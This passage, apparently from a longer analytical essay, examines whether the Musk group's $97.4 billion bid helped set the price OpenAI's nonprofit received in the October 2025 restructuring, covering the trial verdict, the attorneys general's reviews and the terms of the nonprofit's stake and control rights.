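The next day Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike the testimony because Birchall had no personal knowledge of the offer, according to *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck* (Swift, 2026). The jury therefore could not rely on it. Other readers can, but with caution for the same reason, since Birchall could not separate what he knew himself from what lawyers had told him. His testimony is more reliable about the limits of his knowledge. Although he had recruited the investors, he could not say how the group had reached its price, and he knew of no investor with documents from inside OpenAI.

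### Whether the motive matters

If Birchall was right about the purpose, the group made its offer at least partly to influence what somebody else would pay. OpenAI treated that as enough to make the offer a sham. But the group could have had that motive and still been willing to pay, and the money would have been worth the same to the nonprofit whatever Musk's reasons.

Birchall's stated purpose even gave the group a reason to have the money ready, because regulators would be more likely to take the price seriously if the group could pay it. An attorney general who suspected a bluff could ask for bank statements, and OpenAI would have benefited if the group couldn't show it had the money.

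However, a bidder with this motive can afford to offer more than the assets are worth to it, particularly if it expects a refusal. Suppose a rival makes a binding offer and expects to gain $1 billion from the disruption if the board refuses. With an even chance of acceptance, it can offer up to $1 billion too much before it expects to lose money overall. If the chance of acceptance is only 5 percent, it can offer up to $19 billion too much, because a refusal is 19 times as likely as an acceptance.

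These numbers are invented, but Musk's position was closer to the second case. According to OpenAI, Altman and two other founders had refused to give him control in 2017 and again when he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Musk was also suing Altman by the time of the bid, and he can hardly have expected the board to welcome it. His offer was not binding, so the group would not have had to pay an inflated price even if the board had accepted, which removed most of the risk that normally makes a bid informative.

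The offer therefore still has some value as evidence even if the bidders wanted to influence the valuation, but the figure needs more support than their word. Signed commitments from the investors, a deposit, or a valuation by someone other than the lawyer running the lawsuit would have provided it. Baron's $5 million and Birchall's failure to recall any other analysis suggest that there was little such support.

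OpenAI could also have tested whether the offer was genuine. It complained that the group had shown no financing, but the review it described in its counterclaims included no request for proof of funds. Asking would not have obliged the directors to sell or to show a competitor OpenAI's accounts. If the group had failed to answer, OpenAI would have had much better evidence of a sham than the price's alleged reference to a character in a novel, while proof of funds would have made the price much harder for the board to dismiss.

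### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported her saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed, because it depended on the claim against OpenAI, as Local News Matters explained.

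The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets, what those assets were worth, or whether the Musk group had meant to buy them.

A verdict for Musk would not necessarily have settled the nonprofit's worth either. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions, and used that range to calculate how much OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained. That calculation differs from an estimate of what a buyer would pay for the nonprofit's control and its claim on profits. Gonzalez Rogers had found Wazzan's estimate adequately explained, but stressed in the pretrial order that whether she agreed with it was not the issue.

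Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". The judge suggested that he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings on such questions. Some of his antitrust claims remained for a possible second phase of the trial. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the first phase had made them harder to prove, since the judge had remarked on how much competition there was in the industry.

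OpenAI had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware long before the verdict. Gonzalez Rogers had allowed witnesses to say that the negotiations took place, but not what the attorneys general decided.

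## The attorneys general's review and what the nonprofit received

The attorneys general of California and Delaware never arranged the auction that Toberoff had asked them for in January 2025. Both ended their reviews in late October 2025 by agreeing not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Kathy Jennings did not mention the Musk group's offer, an auction or a minimum price when she announced Delaware's decision, and neither did Rob Bonta's office in California's written agreement with OpenAI. Both offices considered whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, but they published very little about how they judged the price.

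### California's answer to Musk

Musk got a more direct answer when he asked California to join his lawsuit. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director suing alongside him, had applied to become relators, private parties whom the attorney general authorizes to sue on the state's behalf. California refused on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that relators generally have no personal stake in what they ask a court for, whereas Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use" (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the office also thought Musk had not adequately shown that the public would benefit.

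Musk's lawyers thought the remark about his own use referred to the offer. They replied that the office had misunderstood the offer, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. They also accused the office of mischaracterizing the group of investors (Eslinger, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*, 2025). In June, Noble refused to reconsider and said she was replying only "as a courtesy" (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

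Noble's reason doesn't affect whether $97.4 billion was a fair price. Every buyer wants an asset for its own purposes, and a selfish buyer's offer is still evidence of what the asset would sell for. But Jared Birchall later testified that the group had wanted to create a bid the attorney general would need to consider, and California's only known reaction was apparently to count the bid against Musk.

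### The nonprofit keeps control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit would control the new company and own a large block of its shares, in an amount "supported by independent financial advisors". Altman told employees that this was "not a sale".

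Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers used the change to dismiss the Musk group's price. The coalition of nonprofits that petitioned Bonta in April had cited the offer when it asked him for a proper valuation of the nonprofit's assets. The lawyers answered that without a change of control the bid "would have no relevance", even if it had been genuine.

A charity that keeps control is not owed a control premium, so OpenAI no longer had to match an offer that included one. But the Musk group had also offered to buy the nonprofit's claim on profits, including everything above the caps. The same letter from OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit would exchange its "current economic interests" for shares, and the nonprofit still had to receive fair value for those interests.

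The offer no longer indicated what fair value might be, because Toberoff had named one price for everything the nonprofit owned without dividing it between control and profits. If control of a $300 billion company carried the usual premium of 20 to 30 percent, it accounted for $60 billion to $90 billion of the offer. That would leave between $7 billion and $37 billion for the claim on profits, or roughly 2 to 12 percent of the company. With a smaller premium, the claim would account for most of the price, so its implied value varies too widely to serve as a minimum.

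### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI first put a dollar figure on the nonprofit's stake in September, when Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that it would exceed $100 billion. The restructuring closed on 28 October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the for-profit, now OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

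The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price is above that level, the more shares the nonprofit receives. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares in the meantime.

The warrant replaces part of the nonprofit's former right to profits above the caps, since both pay off only if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. But the nonprofit would have received all of those profits under the old arrangement, and it now shares them with every other stockholder. OpenAI did not say in its description of the warrant how many additional shares the nonprofit could receive.

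With 26 percent of the shares, the nonprofit could not control the company by ordinary voting. Rose Chan Loui had foreseen this in May, telling Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business* that a minority owner would need outsized voting rights. The solution was a special class of stock, Class N, which only the nonprofit holds. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) and the conditions that Jennings announced set out what the nonprofit can do:

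- It alone appoints the for-profit's directors, and it can remove them.
- The for-profit needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or its material assets, or create new shares that vote on directors.
- Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
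- The for-profit must give it reasonable access to research, models and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The last of these has a financial value that the $130 billion does not include.

It is less certain whether the nonprofit kept all of its old control. Investors in the capped-profit company had accepted that the mission took precedence over profit, and not only on safety and security. The new company's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests on all other matters. The nonprofit can replace directors who balance them badly, but at the closing all of its own directors except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chairman, also sat on the for-profit's board. Jennings required a second nonprofit director to leave the for-profit's board within a year.

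The nonprofit does not have to keep control forever. Its board may give up the Class N shares, which would raise the question of a control premium again. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, and the attorney general may hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

### Who checked the price

The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously. It had independent financial advisers, whom OpenAI did not name in its description of the deal. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction. Attorney General Jennings also hired lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman for the talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

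The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among Jennings's three main concerns, so she was presumably satisfied with the price. But she did not say how much value the nonprofit had given up, or whether Moelis had calculated that value independently or only checked the work of OpenAI's advisers.

California's agreement provides less assurance. Bonta's office agreed not to object, and said it was relying "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement mentions the attorney general's advisers but does not name them or describe any valuation by them. It protects the state if OpenAI left out material facts, and Bonta reserved all his rights.

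Under the weak version of the minimum-price argument, OpenAI's board could accept less than Musk's offer if it explained why. It may have explained privately, since both attorneys general had months to ask, but nobody outside the negotiations can check any such explanation.

### Comparing the stake with the offer

The nonprofit's $130 billion stake was worth a third more than the $97.4 billion the Musk group had offered, not counting the warrant or the control the nonprofit kept.

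OpenAI's value had risen a great deal in between, though. In February the offer equaled 32 to 37 percent of the valuations then under discussion. The same percentages of $500 billion are $160 billion to $185 billion, well above $130 billion.

| Way of measuring the offer | Amount | The $130 billion stake by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars, as made in February 2025 | $97.4 billion | 33% higher |
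| As 32% of the company ($300 billion valuation) | $162 billion | 20% lower |
| As 37% of the company ($260 billion valuation) | $187 billion | 31% lower |

The lower percentage is probably fairer, because the $300 billion valuation seems to have included the money OpenAI was about to raise. Neither comparison shows whether the nonprofit received enough, though.

The dollar comparison assumes that a February price still applied in October. Fair market value depends on an asset's worth when the owner parts with it, and the offer had lapsed by October. The percentage comparison assumes that the group would have raised its price in step with OpenAI's valuation, which nobody in the group had promised to do. If the board had accepted in February, the nonprofit would have missed the rise in valuation.

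Both comparisons also set the group's offer, which covered control and profits together, against a payment for the claim on profits alone. If a normal control premium accounted for most of the offer, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was at least twice what the group had implicitly offered for the claim on profits, but if control was worth little, the stake was well below the percentage the group had offered.

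The nonprofit could also have spent or reinvested $97.4 billion in cash at once, whereas it received shares. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced in October 2025 an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, but the nonprofit will presumably have to sell shares to pay for most of it. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. But its shares gained value within weeks. The nonprofit's tax filing valued its equity at $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The total of $167 billion, about 70 percent more than the offer, made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The report added that the figure had almost certainly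 grown during 2026.

### Whether the nonprofit was underpaid

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen proposed a minimum that did not depend on Musk's bid. In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written the day after OpenAI announced the $100 billion figure, he argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would be worth if it had kept the caps, in return for giving them up. The reasoning is that lifting the caps transfers profits from the nonprofit to the shareholders, so the increase in the value of their shares roughly equals the nonprofit's loss.

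By this test, the final stake of $130 billion was enough only if OpenAI would have been worth at least $370 billion with the caps in place. Nobody can observe that value. Weissman thought the difference could well be more than $100 billion, since investors had reportedly made their money conditional on the change. However, some of the increase would have come from OpenAI's ability to raise capital more easily, which is a gain for the company and not a loss to the nonprofit. Investors would also have had little reason to want the change if the nonprofit received the whole benefit.

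OpenAI's case for the exchange was partly about timing. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas its old claim might have paid very little for many years. Altman had argued in May that capping profits made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. If he was right, profits above the caps had become less likely, and the nonprofit was giving up less than it seemed.

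Investors cared a lot about removing the caps, even though they were unlikely to reach them. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their May letter that investors wanted traditional equity they could easily understand, and that many had declined to invest without it. This is plausible, but it does not show that the caps were worth little. An investor deciding whether to put billions into OpenAI would care about the small chance of an enormous return, and profits above the caps used to belong to the nonprofit.

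Weissman also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. If so, keeping control was of little benefit, and the 26 percent stake has to be judged as payment for nearly everything the nonprofit once had. He wanted the shares to go to independent charities, because he expected a nonprofit that answered to its own company to spend the money in that company's interests. Jennings and Bonta wrote the control rights down in detail, which makes them easier to enforce but does not guarantee that the board will use them.

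Toberoff called the settlement a "hastily arranged deal" that could not make OpenAI's conduct lawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction only about two weeks before the two signed the agreement. But by then Delaware's review had lasted a year, and California had been asking about the assets for ten months.

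### Whether the offer changed the terms

The nonprofit's stake was worth far more in October 2025 than press reports had suggested before Musk's offer. Most of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation, not from the offer. In October 2024, the press reported a stake of at least 25 percent, and the nonprofit eventually received 26 percent. At a company value of $500 billion, the extra percentage point is worth $5 billion.

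There is a better case that the terms improved in other ways. In 2024, the 25 percent was apparently meant to pay the nonprofit for giving up both control and its claim on profits. In the final deal, the nonprofit kept control and also received a warrant. The $30 billion reported in January 2025 was a smaller share, only 19 percent of the company's last completed valuation, so the terms moved in the nonprofit's favor between January and October.

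OpenAI said it decided to leave the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings attributed the decision to "engagement and prompting" by her office and Bonta's. OpenAI had good reason not to credit Musk while it was suing him, but the attorneys general had asked about the nonprofit's assets and fair treatment months before he made an offer. The board was also under pressure from the petition, former employees and Musk's lawsuit, in which the judge had offered an early trial.

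The offer could still have contributed to the decision to keep the nonprofit in control. That decision meant OpenAI did not have to pay the nonprofit for control, which became more attractive once a bidder had offered nearly $100 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers used this advantage within days of the May announcement, but that does not show that the board had it in mind when it decided. The first figure OpenAI announced, more than $100 billion, was just above the Musk group's price, which may also point to the offer's influence, but the board might have chosen such a round number anyway.

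There is probably better evidence in the financial analysis the board commissioned when the letter of intent arrived, and in the later work by its advisers and by Moelis. If any of this work compared the nonprofit's stake with the $97.4 billion, the offer helped set the price.
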